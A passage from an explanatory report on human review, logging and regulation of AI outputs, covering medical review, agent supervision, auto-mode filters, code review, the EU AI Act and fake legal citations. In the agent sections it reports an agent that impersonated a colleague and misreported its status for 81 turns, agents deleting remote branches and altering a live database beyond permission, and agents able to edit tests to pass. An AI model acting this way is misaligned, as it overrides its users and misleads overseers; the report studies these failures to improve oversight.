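| A second reviewer catches a tenth of the rest | 20 | 30 |
| Review of 200 uncertain outputs that contain 30 of the 50 errors | 20 | 30 |
| Review of 200 uncertain outputs that contain 15 of the 50 errors | 10 | 40 |

Selective review catches more errors than skimming everything if the uncertain outputs contain most of the errors, but fewer if they contain only 15 of the 50, because nobody will look at the other 35. Wu and colleagues write that current models cannot reliably signal their uncertainty. Omissions are again difficult to flag, because a model that never evaluated ketoacidosis as a possibility has no uncertainty about it to signal.

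A company can reduce this risk by also reviewing a random sample of the confident outputs. This won't catch many errors, but the company can use the sample to estimate how many the arrangement is missing.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Some organisations reduce review in stages as a system builds a track record. A pilot in Utah that began in October 2026 lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

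Only the first stage can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it, though the later checks may lead the company to fix a recurring fault.

A hundred patients is a small number to base that change on. If physicians notice every error and find none in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. If they notice only a third of errors, like the doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment, it could be as high as about 9%. After 500 patients with no errors found, these upper limits fall to about 0.6% and 1.8%.

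| Errors found | Highest plausible error rate if physicians notice all errors | If they notice a third |
|---|---|---|
| None in 100 prescriptions | About 3% | About 9% |
| None in 500 prescriptions | About 0.6% | About 1.8% |

The pilot also limits harm by letting the AI choose only from a short list of topical treatments, so a wrong choice will usually do much less damage than a wrong dose of a blood thinner. For acne creams, relaxing review after 100 patients may be reasonable even with an error rate of several per cent. The same schedule would be reckless for a drug that can kill, unless the physicians had first shown, for example in a test with planted errors, that they catch nearly all the mistakes in the cases they review.

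## Can people review the work of AI agents?

People can review the work of AI agents, but approving every step is a poor way to do it. An agent can take hundreds of steps before there is a result to check, whereas a doctor checking a drafted reply has one paragraph to read. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Limiting what the agent can do and asking people about fewer, more important decisions looks more promising.

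### What changes over many steps

Longer tasks give reviewers more to read. If an agent takes 200 steps and a person spends thirty seconds on each, the review takes an hour and forty minutes, which may be longer than the task would take by hand.

Mistakes also carry forward, because each step builds on earlier ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Anyone who checked on the agent during those turns would have seen no problem except that a colleague was slow to reply.

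Wang and colleagues used Claude to trace the errors in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The typical error began 18% of the way through the run and became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of these no agent acted on it. This is mildly encouraging for human review, since a careful reader could have found that evidence. But the findings rely on Claude's tracing, and in 37 of 88 runs Claude placed the start of the error earlier than the step that human labellers had considered decisive. The study also covers only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents make early errors and recover.

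Someone who reads only an agent's finished work learns of irreversible actions too late to stop them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from inside the company, including one in which Claude misread an instruction and deleted branches of code on a remote server, and another in which it tried to alter a live database. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled agent actions were irreversible, but at that rate an agent that takes 200 actions would take one or two irreversible ones on average.

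### Ways to supervise an agent

A person can approve each step, approve a plan and let the agent carry it out, check the finished work, or step in during the run if something looks wrong.

| Method | What the person looks at | Can it stop an irreversible action? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each step | One command at a time | Yes | Many requests, each with little context |
| Approving a plan | The intended approach | Only if the plan mentions the action | The agent may depart from the plan |
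| Checking the finished work | The result | No | The result may hide how the agent got there |
| Watching for exceptions | Alerts, or a glance at a running session | Only if someone notices in time | Nobody looks at problems that raise no alert |

Programmers seem to move from approving each step to watching for problems as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring. That may be right, but people who approve less beforehand also have more to correct afterwards. The figures also don't show how many harmful actions nobody interrupted.

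Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who keeps three or four sessions open and checks in when needed, but goes back to reviewing each action when the work affects other teams. This is sensible because the engineer will probably notice a mistake in their own project but may never hear about one in someone else's.

### How companies supervise their agents

Most companies that deployed agents in 2025 gave them little freedom. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 deployed systems in 26 domains and interviewed 20 teams. Of the 60 builders who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, including 47% who said fewer than five. Of the 31 who described how they evaluated their agent, 74% relied mainly on human evaluation, which could mean that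 experts tested the agent during development or approved its actions in use.

The teams deliberately limited their agents, accepting less capability so that they could control them. In 16 of the 20 interviewed teams' systems, developers set the sequence of tasks in advance and the agent only completed each task.

The survey over-represents the researchers' professional contacts, and its answers are at least a year old. Anthropic found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. In traffic from its business customers, 73% of agent actions appeared to involve a person in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks but 67% for complex ones, which give people more to check. Claude estimated these shares from the recorded traffic, so they leave out any review that took place elsewhere.

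### Knowing when to ask

An agent needs much less supervision if it asks for help when it is likely to be wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether an intensive care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence level. Answers above a chosen level would go straight through, and the rest would go to a human reviewer. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

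share of final answers that are right = (share accepted × share of those that are right) + (share reviewed × share the reviewer gets right)

Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's confidence level on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. To qualify, a system had to show with 95% confidence that at least 76% of its final answers would be right. Two systems with almost the same accuracy needed quite different amounts of review.

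| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without any review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to a reviewer | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Right answers among those accepted without review (calculated) | 78% | 84% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy at which the system still qualifies | 80.5% | 67.7% |

GPT-5.4 would send reviewers 96 more cases per 1,000 than Sonnet 5, or about a third more work. Its confidence predicted its mistakes less reliably, so it had to refer more cases to catch enough wrong answers. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well a system's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A company that picks an agent by accuracy alone therefore can't tell how many reviewers it will need.

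A comparison at a single target is noisy, though. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was a better guide to whether it was right. Yet Qwen needed human review of 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because Qwen's reported confidence levels left no usable cut-off close to the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values and met the target only by sending every case to a person.

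The study's greater weakness is that no human reviewed anything in it. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of the referred cases right, but the doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment caught only a third of the errors in drafted replies. By a rough calculation, reviewers who caught errors at that rate would get 64% of Sonnet 5's referred cases right and 76% of GPT-5.4's. Neither system would then qualify, although Sonnet 5 would come close.

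Some of the teams in Pan and colleagues' study have a second model score each answer. Experts then read the doubtful answers and a random sample of the others. Claude Code sometimes stops to ask the user questions, and does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

### Approval prompts

Claude Code used to ask for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were presumably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, which suggests they read plans more closely. The rejections are weaker evidence that users would spot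 a dangerous plan, since people also reject plans because they want something else.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to test whether people notice danger, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

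The testers may have been careless because they weren't working on their own projects, though they knew somebody was evaluating them. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace the prompts. Even if programmers rejected three times as many such commands when working on their own code, they would still approve more than half.

Many users had already given up on prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them altogether.

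### Automated checks instead of prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its main individual and team plans. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review.

Claude Code's auto mode automatically filters the agent's actions. Reading files needs no check, and neither does editing files inside the project, because users can review those edits later. For most other actions, a model makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs toward blocking. If it flags an action, it checks again with more reasoning. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't affect its decision. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

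The filter blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%. The testers stopped only six of the 116 that it missed. Asking the testers as well as using the filter would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943, but would have interrupted them all day.

In Anthropic's tests, an earlier version of the filter did somewhat worse on real mistakes. It missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone further than the company's employees wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. When it missed an action, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as permission. A request to clean up code, for instance, doesn't necessarily include permission to overwrite its history. The filter also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

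Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users mostly chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Anthropic still tells users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. The testers' results suggest that this advice works only if the person has a handful of commands to approve that day rather than several hundred.

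### Reviewing AI-written code

Programmers usually propose changes to shared code as pull requests, which others can read and comment on before someone merges them into the project. The most detailed evidence on how people check agents' finished work comes from public pull requests on GitHub, a code-hosting site.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that, within projects that had both agent-written and human-written pull requests, a person took part in about 30% of the agent-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones. However, about a quarter of people's comments on agent-written requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human-written requests. Of 33,596 agent-written requests overall, 61% had no recorded review and about 84% had no recorded human participation, but these totals mix very different projects.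 Some developers may also have read the code without leaving a record.

People now review more of the code that agents write. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for human-written code. In 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, however, the only human reviewer was the developer who had started the agent. Agarwal and colleagues warn that agents' code receives more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as independent, and less if not. The developer is hardly independent, having asked for the code and wanting to use it.

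Agents' pull requests get through review several times faster than people's, but they don't necessarily take less effort to review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that requests from four of five agents drew more comments than human-written ones, although Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' requests drew less discussion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.

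Reviewers may become less strict over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code over seven months of 2025. From the first half of their reviews to the second, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Yu and colleagues suspect that habit and a growing backlog caused these changes, partly because the reviewers who became more lenient were also the ones who commented less. But they can't rule out that the code improved, which would justify approving more of it.

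None of these studies measures how many defects reviewers catch. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) checked whether merged requests needed a fix within 30 days, as a sign of defects that reviewers had missed. Within the same projects, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' code, with a plausible range of 1.10 to 2.39.

| Measure | Agent-written | Human-written | Source |
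|---|---|---|---|
| A person took part in the review, in projects with both kinds | 30% | 31% | Duma and colleagues |
| Only the developer behind the request checked it | 40.1% | 21.5% | Agarwal and colleagues |
| Merged code needed a confirmed fix within 30 days | 3.7% | 2.3% | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues |

The higher fix rate may overstate the difference in quality. The agent that wrote the code also wrote about 70% of the fixes to it, and developers who can get a repair with so little effort may fix small faults they would otherwise leave alone. Both rates also exclude defects that nobody noticed within a month. The data end in July 2025, so they are weak evidence about today's models.

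Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also found that, within a project, an agent's request with ten times as many commits (separately saved changes) had about six times the odds of needing a fix. The number of commits may therefore help reviewers who are short of time decide which requests to check most closely.

### What makes review easier

Automatic tests can check code every time an agent changes it, but Pan and colleagues found that programming is unusual in this respect. A team whose agent handles insurance approvals may learn of a mistake only when a patient's treatment is delayed or the company loses money. Even in programming, tests find only the faults somebody thought to test for, and an agent that can edit the tests can make them pass without fixing the code.

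A second model can help where no such tests exist. In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026), people judged whether two business agents had completed their tasks. With help from an automated judge, their accuracy rose from 67.9% to 82.1% for one agent and from 75.0% to 81.7% for the other. Unlike the doctors in most of the medical trials, they also did better with this help than the model did alone, though this wasn't a controlled experiment.

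Limited permissions protect against mistakes that neither tests nor people notice. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that can read a company's systems and write bug reports but can't change anything. Another has only the access rights of the employee it works for. Other teams keep the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and run rule-based checks before its changes reach live systems. Unlike a human reviewer's attention, these limits don't weaken over hundreds of steps.

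Companies can also make more actions reversible, for example by having an agent move files to a folder that empties after 30 days instead of deleting them. But undoing an action isn't always enough. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been sufficient in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. In such cases, someone has to find and correct the fault before restarting the agent.

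Reviewing an agent's work requires a log of its commands and their results, because the agent's own account may be wrong, as it was for the agent waiting to hear from Alex Turner. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that recent models are becoming harder to monitor.

A detailed log can also show that something other than the agent caused a failure. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, a model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The people who labelled these runs had mostly blamed one of the other agents.

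## Do rules that require logging and review work?

The EU has made logging and human oversight a legal duty for some AI systems, but the duty doesn't apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet tell whether it works. The closest evidence comes from the courts, where lawyers had to check their filings long before language models existed, yet many have still cited invented cases. Rules that require review would probably achieve more if they set a standard for how well reviewers perform, because a reviewer who misses most errors still satisfies a rule that only requires a reviewer.

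### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's logging and oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk purposes, such as screening job applicants, deciding on welfare benefits and identifying people at a distance by their faces. Annex I covers regulated products that contain AI, such as medical devices and lifts.

Suppose a recruitment company uses a language model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain uses the tool to hire staff. Under the Act, the recruitment company is the provider of the high-risk system, even though another company trained the model, and the supermarket chain is the deployer.

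Article 12 requires the recruitment company to build the tool so that it records events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help identify risks and let both companies monitor the tool. Article 14 requires the tool to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes enabling them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 sets out the supermarket's duties.

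| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build in automatic logging |
| 14 | Provider | Enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, watch for automation bias, overrule the system and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(2) | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need |
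| 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system; if it may present a risk, suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

OpenAI and Anthropic normally keep API traffic for only 30 days. If the ranking tool sends its prompts to one of them, the recruitment company or the supermarket will need to keep its own records for the full six months.

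The Act specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. That log must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, but EU or national law can waive this for police and border control. The ranking tool's log doesn't have to show who reviewed a rejection or how long they spent on it.

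The duty concerning automation bias is also weak, because a manager who knows about the bias can still accept a bad ranking at the end of a long day. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility unevenly between providers and deployers. Article 14 addresses the provider, which can improve the tool's design, but the supermarket, as the deployer, decides how many applications a manager has to review in an hour.

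Most of the uses described in earlier sections fall outside these duties. A tool that drafts replies to patients is probably not high-risk unless it counts as a medical device. Programming agents usually aren't high-risk, and neither are general chatbots like the one the Tumbler Ridge attacker used. The duties therefore mainly address errors in a limited set of decisions and do little about the misuse that providers look for in their logs.

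### Later dates and an exemption

The duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026.

According to the amending law, the delay was due to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The law also softened a general duty to train staff. Companies that provide or use AI previously had to ensure their staff understood it well enough, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding.

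A system that is on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the recruitment company launches its tool in November 2027 and leaves the design alone, the duties may never apply to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The exemption rewards companies for launching early. Companies often replace the model underlying a product, so the number of language model products the exemption covers could depend largely on whether doing so counts as a significant change.

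### Voluntary guidance in the United States

NIST's guidance is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces no fine. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) notes that NIST's general AI framework recommends that organisations define and document how people will oversee their systems. In 2024, NIST added a Generative AI Profile, which lists over-reliance on AI among the risks and suggests actions to reduce it. One is to check the sources and citations in a model's output before release and during use.

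This guidance is good advice for companies that already want to review their models' work, but it gives other companies little reason to start unless their customers insist or a court treats it as evidence of what a careful company would do.

### Invented cases in court

American lawyers have a stricter duty. Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its contents, even if another person or a model wrote it. Checking that a cited case exists is also about as easy as checking a model's output can be, since a lawyer can look it up in a database within a minute or so.

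In Mata v. Avianca, decided in New York in June 2023, two lawyers failed to review legal research that one of them had done with ChatGPT. They represented a man suing an airline over an injury, and their filing cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such incidents, records that the lawyers at first stood by the cases when the court questioned them, and submitted what they presented as copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

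Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He fined them partly for failing to check and partly for what they did after others had raised the problem.

Many more cases followed that famous one. On 23 November 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put Charlotin's count at 2,334 worldwide. The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. It can't include fake citations that nobody noticed.

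Most of the people in the database aren't lawyers. The legal data company Vaquill analysed the 1,492 American entries in October 2026 and found that 885 involved people representing themselves, who have no law licence to lose. Lawyers were involved in 587 entries.

Some of those lawyers may not have realised they were relying on a model. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post that quotes the Guardian, describes a senior prosecutor in England who cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. The reference reportedly came from an AI answer in an internet search. Specialist legal research tools also make errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article that found invented or false material in 17% to 33% of answers from leading tools, though those tools are now old.

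### Penalties

Penalties range from a warning to a suspension. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports a $1,000 fine plus a three-hour course on using AI. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a case in which a federal judge removed a lawyer and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

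| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Mata v. Avianca (2023) | $5,000 |
| People v. Crabill (2023) | Suspension for a year and a day, of which the lawyer had to serve 90 days |
| Couvrette v. Wisnovsky (2025–26) | $110,204, the largest sum in Vaquill's count |
| Fletcher v. Experian (2026) | $2,500 |
| Lnu v. Blanche (2026) | $2,500 for each lawyer and six months' suspension from practising before the court |

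Vaquill found a sum of money in only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. The median sum was $3,000, and the sums include the other side's legal fees as well as fines. In 116 of the entries, the lawyer received a professional sanction.

A typical fine is too small to deter anyone by itself. Suppose that checking every citation in a brief takes two hours, worth $600 to the lawyer, and that one unchecked brief in 100 leads to a $3,000 penalty. Skipping the check saves $600 and adds an average of $30 in penalties. A lawyer who thought only about money would skip it unless the other consequences, such as lost clients or a suspension, cost at least $57,000 per penalty. They may well cost that much, but they can deter only lawyers who consider them before filing.

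Judges also use penalties to encourage honesty afterwards. In Fletcher, the court wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter sanction if the lawyer had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming.

### Have the penalties slowed the flow?

The penalties didn't stop the early growth. By Vaquill's count, American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

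The worldwide quarterly total has since begun to fall. Charlotin logged 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, a drop of almost a fifth. He had logged only 117 for the fourth quarter by 23 November, but that figure will rise because the quarter had five weeks left and some decisions are logged after the quarter in which they were made. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, so at least 33 of those must have been decisions from earlier quarters.

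Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for the decline. If that is right, we can learn little from the decline about whether penalties work. Lawyers may be no more careful than before, and may cite fewer invented cases only because their tools produce fewer.

British figures haven't fallen in the same way. Lee's *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026) counted 76 confirmed or suspected cases by 3 September, and Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 eight weeks later, though better searching could explain some of the increase. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes a separate search of published judgments, which found at least 25 cases in 2026 affected by undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that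 an AI had made up.

The errors may also be getting harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a US appeals court that said in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. A lawyer who checks only that a case exists won't find these. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which the defendants complained of invented quotations in the other side's brief. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected version that dropped the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. This resembles the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, in which doctors were much more likely to accept a wrong answer if a genuine citation seemed to support it.

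All these figures are counts of failures, so they don't measure how often the duty to check succeeds. The legal software company Clio, in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, compared about 955 known American cases with roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023, or one for every 41,000. This low rate is weak evidence that checking works, because many of those lawsuits involved no AI and nobody knows how many fake citations went unnoticed. No one has measured the more useful figure, which is the share of AI-assisted filings that contain an error the lawyer should have caught.

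Court cases show that a duty to check citations, backed by personal liability, still leaves hundreds of failures a year, even though this is one of the easiest checks. Courts are also unusually well placed to catch these errors, because the opposing side wants to find fake citations and the judge may look them up. By contrast, a rejected job applicant never sees the ranking tool's output and has no one to challenge it on their behalf.

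### Deloitte's refund

Consultants' reports face no such opponent. In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a review of the computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The consultancy Deloitte had produced it for about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a nonexistent book, and found other invented references. The review also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

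In October, Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the firm's use of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the review's recommendations hadn't changed.

Deloitte and the department both had good reason to check the references, but neither caught the problem before publication. Rudge caught it because he knew the field. The error cost Deloitte a partial refund, but only because an outsider happened to read a long government document closely. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI*, found that the lesson hadn't spread far. Eight months after Deloitte's correction, another large consultancy was in trouble over AI-invented material in a report about AI.

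### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of those algorithms. He argued that the policies have two faults.

Rules that require human review assume abilities that people mostly lack. A policy may require a caseworker to follow an algorithm when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, but experiments suggest that people can't reliably tell which it is. They accept bad advice and reject good advice, and explaining how the algorithm works often doesn't help.

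The policies also make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of an inaccurate algorithm by pointing out that a caseworker makes the final decision. It can then use the algorithm while the caseworker takes the blame for mistakes. Naito cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, who calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

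Green therefore wanted to shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that the people overseeing the algorithm can do what the policy expects of them. Without that evidence, it couldn't rely on oversight to make the algorithm safe. The public would then review the proposal and decide whether to approve it.

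The first part of the argument is strong, but Green's evidence comes mostly from algorithms that produce scores or predictions. Research on people who check text is more mixed, since transcriptionists did far better with dictated notes than doctors did with AI-drafted replies. People evidently can oversee some tasks well, which makes Green's remedy more attractive because testing each task would show where review works.

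The claim about legitimacy is plausible but harder to test. One critic quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complained that "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". But nobody has shown how many flawed systems agencies would have abandoned if they couldn't have promised a human reviewer.

Requiring proof in advance also has drawbacks. Agencies rarely have to prove that their existing staff decide well without an algorithm, so a strict test could keep out a system that would make fewer mistakes than the people it replaced. Passing a test once also doesn't guarantee that review will stay good, because reviewers may become more lenient with habit, as Yu and colleagues suspected in their study of AI-written code.

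### Designing for unreliable reviewers

Johann Laux, a legal scholar at the Oxford Internet Institute, accepts that individual overseers are unreliable but thinks good institutions can make up for it. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Laux compared the problem with democratic government. Because democracies don't assume that officials are wise or honest, they limit terms of office, make officials give reasons, have several people decide together and let courts review the result. Laux proposed applying similar principles to the people who oversee AI.

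The supermarket could require managers to give a reason for agreeing with a rejection as well as for disagreeing. It could also have two managers judge difficult cases separately, have someone from outside the hiring team recheck a sample of decisions, and let applicants appeal.

The ABA Journal reported that American courts have reprimanded lawyers for failing to notice fake citations in their opponents' filings, and in at least two cases refused them legal fees or other relief. An opposing lawyer is a better reviewer than a colleague because they gain from finding the mistake.

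But institutions can't give reviewers knowledge that none of them has. Two managers who both trust the ranking too much will confirm each other's mistakes, and an appeal helps only applicants who suspect something went wrong. Each extra layer of review also takes time.

Green and Laux both expect individual reviewers to fail, but they differ over what to do until there is evidence that oversight works. Green would keep the system out of use until then, while Laux would try to improve the oversight that the AI Act already requires. Green's rule seems right where a wrong decision can ruin someone's life and they have little chance of appeal. For the supermarket, it would probably be enough to start with close supervision and publish how well that supervision works.

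### What a rule could measure

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a choice between simple checklists, which may not reveal whether oversight works, and experiments, which are more informative but take a lot of effort. A good checklist is still better than nothing. A guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often present an organisational chart as evidence of oversight. It recommends naming the reviewer and recording what they can decide, what should make them intervene and whom they should alert.

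A regulator could go further and require a minimum catch rate, which the deployer would measure with planted errors. Suppose reviewers must catch at least half of all errors. To show this with 95% confidence, they would have to catch at least 37 of 60 planted errors. Reviewers who catch 70% of errors on average would pass about 94% of the time, and reviewers who catch a third, like the doctors in the experiment by Biro and colleagues, would almost never pass.

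The rule should also limit how many correct outputs reviewers may reject. Otherwise, a company could pass by telling its reviewers to reject anything that looks slightly odd.

The time available per output is much easier to measure, because a regulator can calculate it without judging any individual decision. Naito's condition for real review is that the total time needed to review the outputs must not exceed the time the reviewers have. If ten reviewers each have 1,200 hours a year and share 120,000 outputs, they have six minutes per output. If the number of outputs doubles and no staff are added, they have three minutes.

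There is some evidence that reviewers do worse work when they have less time. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. Once promoted, they searched less, granted more patents, and granted patents that were less likely to be valid. Hiring more reviewers may help only for a while. If the reviewing work grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff once lets them keep up for only another 2.6 years. This applies mainly to places like courts and patent offices, where anyone can submit more documents, and less to a hospital with a fairly steady number of patients.

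The power to overrule is the hardest of the three to measure. Article 14 already requires that overseers be able to disregard or reverse an output, but a reviewer who has to justify every disagreement to a superior, and never an agreement, will learn to agree. A regulator could ask how often reviewers overruled the system, how long overruling took compared with approving, and how often someone more senior reversed the reviewer.

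| Measure | How to obtain it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Plant known errors and count those that reviewers stop | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Correct outputs spoiled | Have an expert recheck a sample of overruled outputs | The expert can be wrong too |
| Time per case | Divide reviewers' hours by the number of outputs | Reviewers may have the time but not use it |
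| Power to overrule | Count overruled outputs and how many of those decisions a superior reversed | A low count may only mean that the system is rarely wrong |

The EU could still build such measures into its rules, because the technical standards for high-risk systems are late and the Commission has to publish guidelines on applying Articles 12, 14 and 26. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to draw on research into automation bias. The guidelines could recommend that logs record who reviewed each output, when they opened it and what they decided. A regulator could then work out most of these figures from the log and would need a separate test only for the catch rate and the spoiled outputs.

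## What do logging and review cost, and where can they not reach?

Detailed logs make it easier to trace misuse and to check reviewers' work, but they also create a store of private conversations that hackers can steal, courts can demand and strangers can read. Human review costs money and can distress reviewers. Developers also have no logs to review when someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computer.

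### Leaks

The reported leaks of ChatGPT conversations have been fairly small. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in March 2023 after a bug showed some users the titles of other people's chats. The Decoder later reported that a user had found unfamiliar conversations in his own history. Morris (2024) reported in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* that ChatGPT's Mac app stored conversations as plain text, which a hacker could easily read.

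These cases involved chat histories and an app, so they are weak evidence about how well OpenAI protects the logs it searches for abuse. But a breach could do more damage the longer a provider keeps its logs. If a provider handles 10 million conversations a day, a thief who copies 30 days of logs gets 300 million of them, and a thief who copies a year of logs gets more than 3.6 billion.

### The order to keep deleted chats

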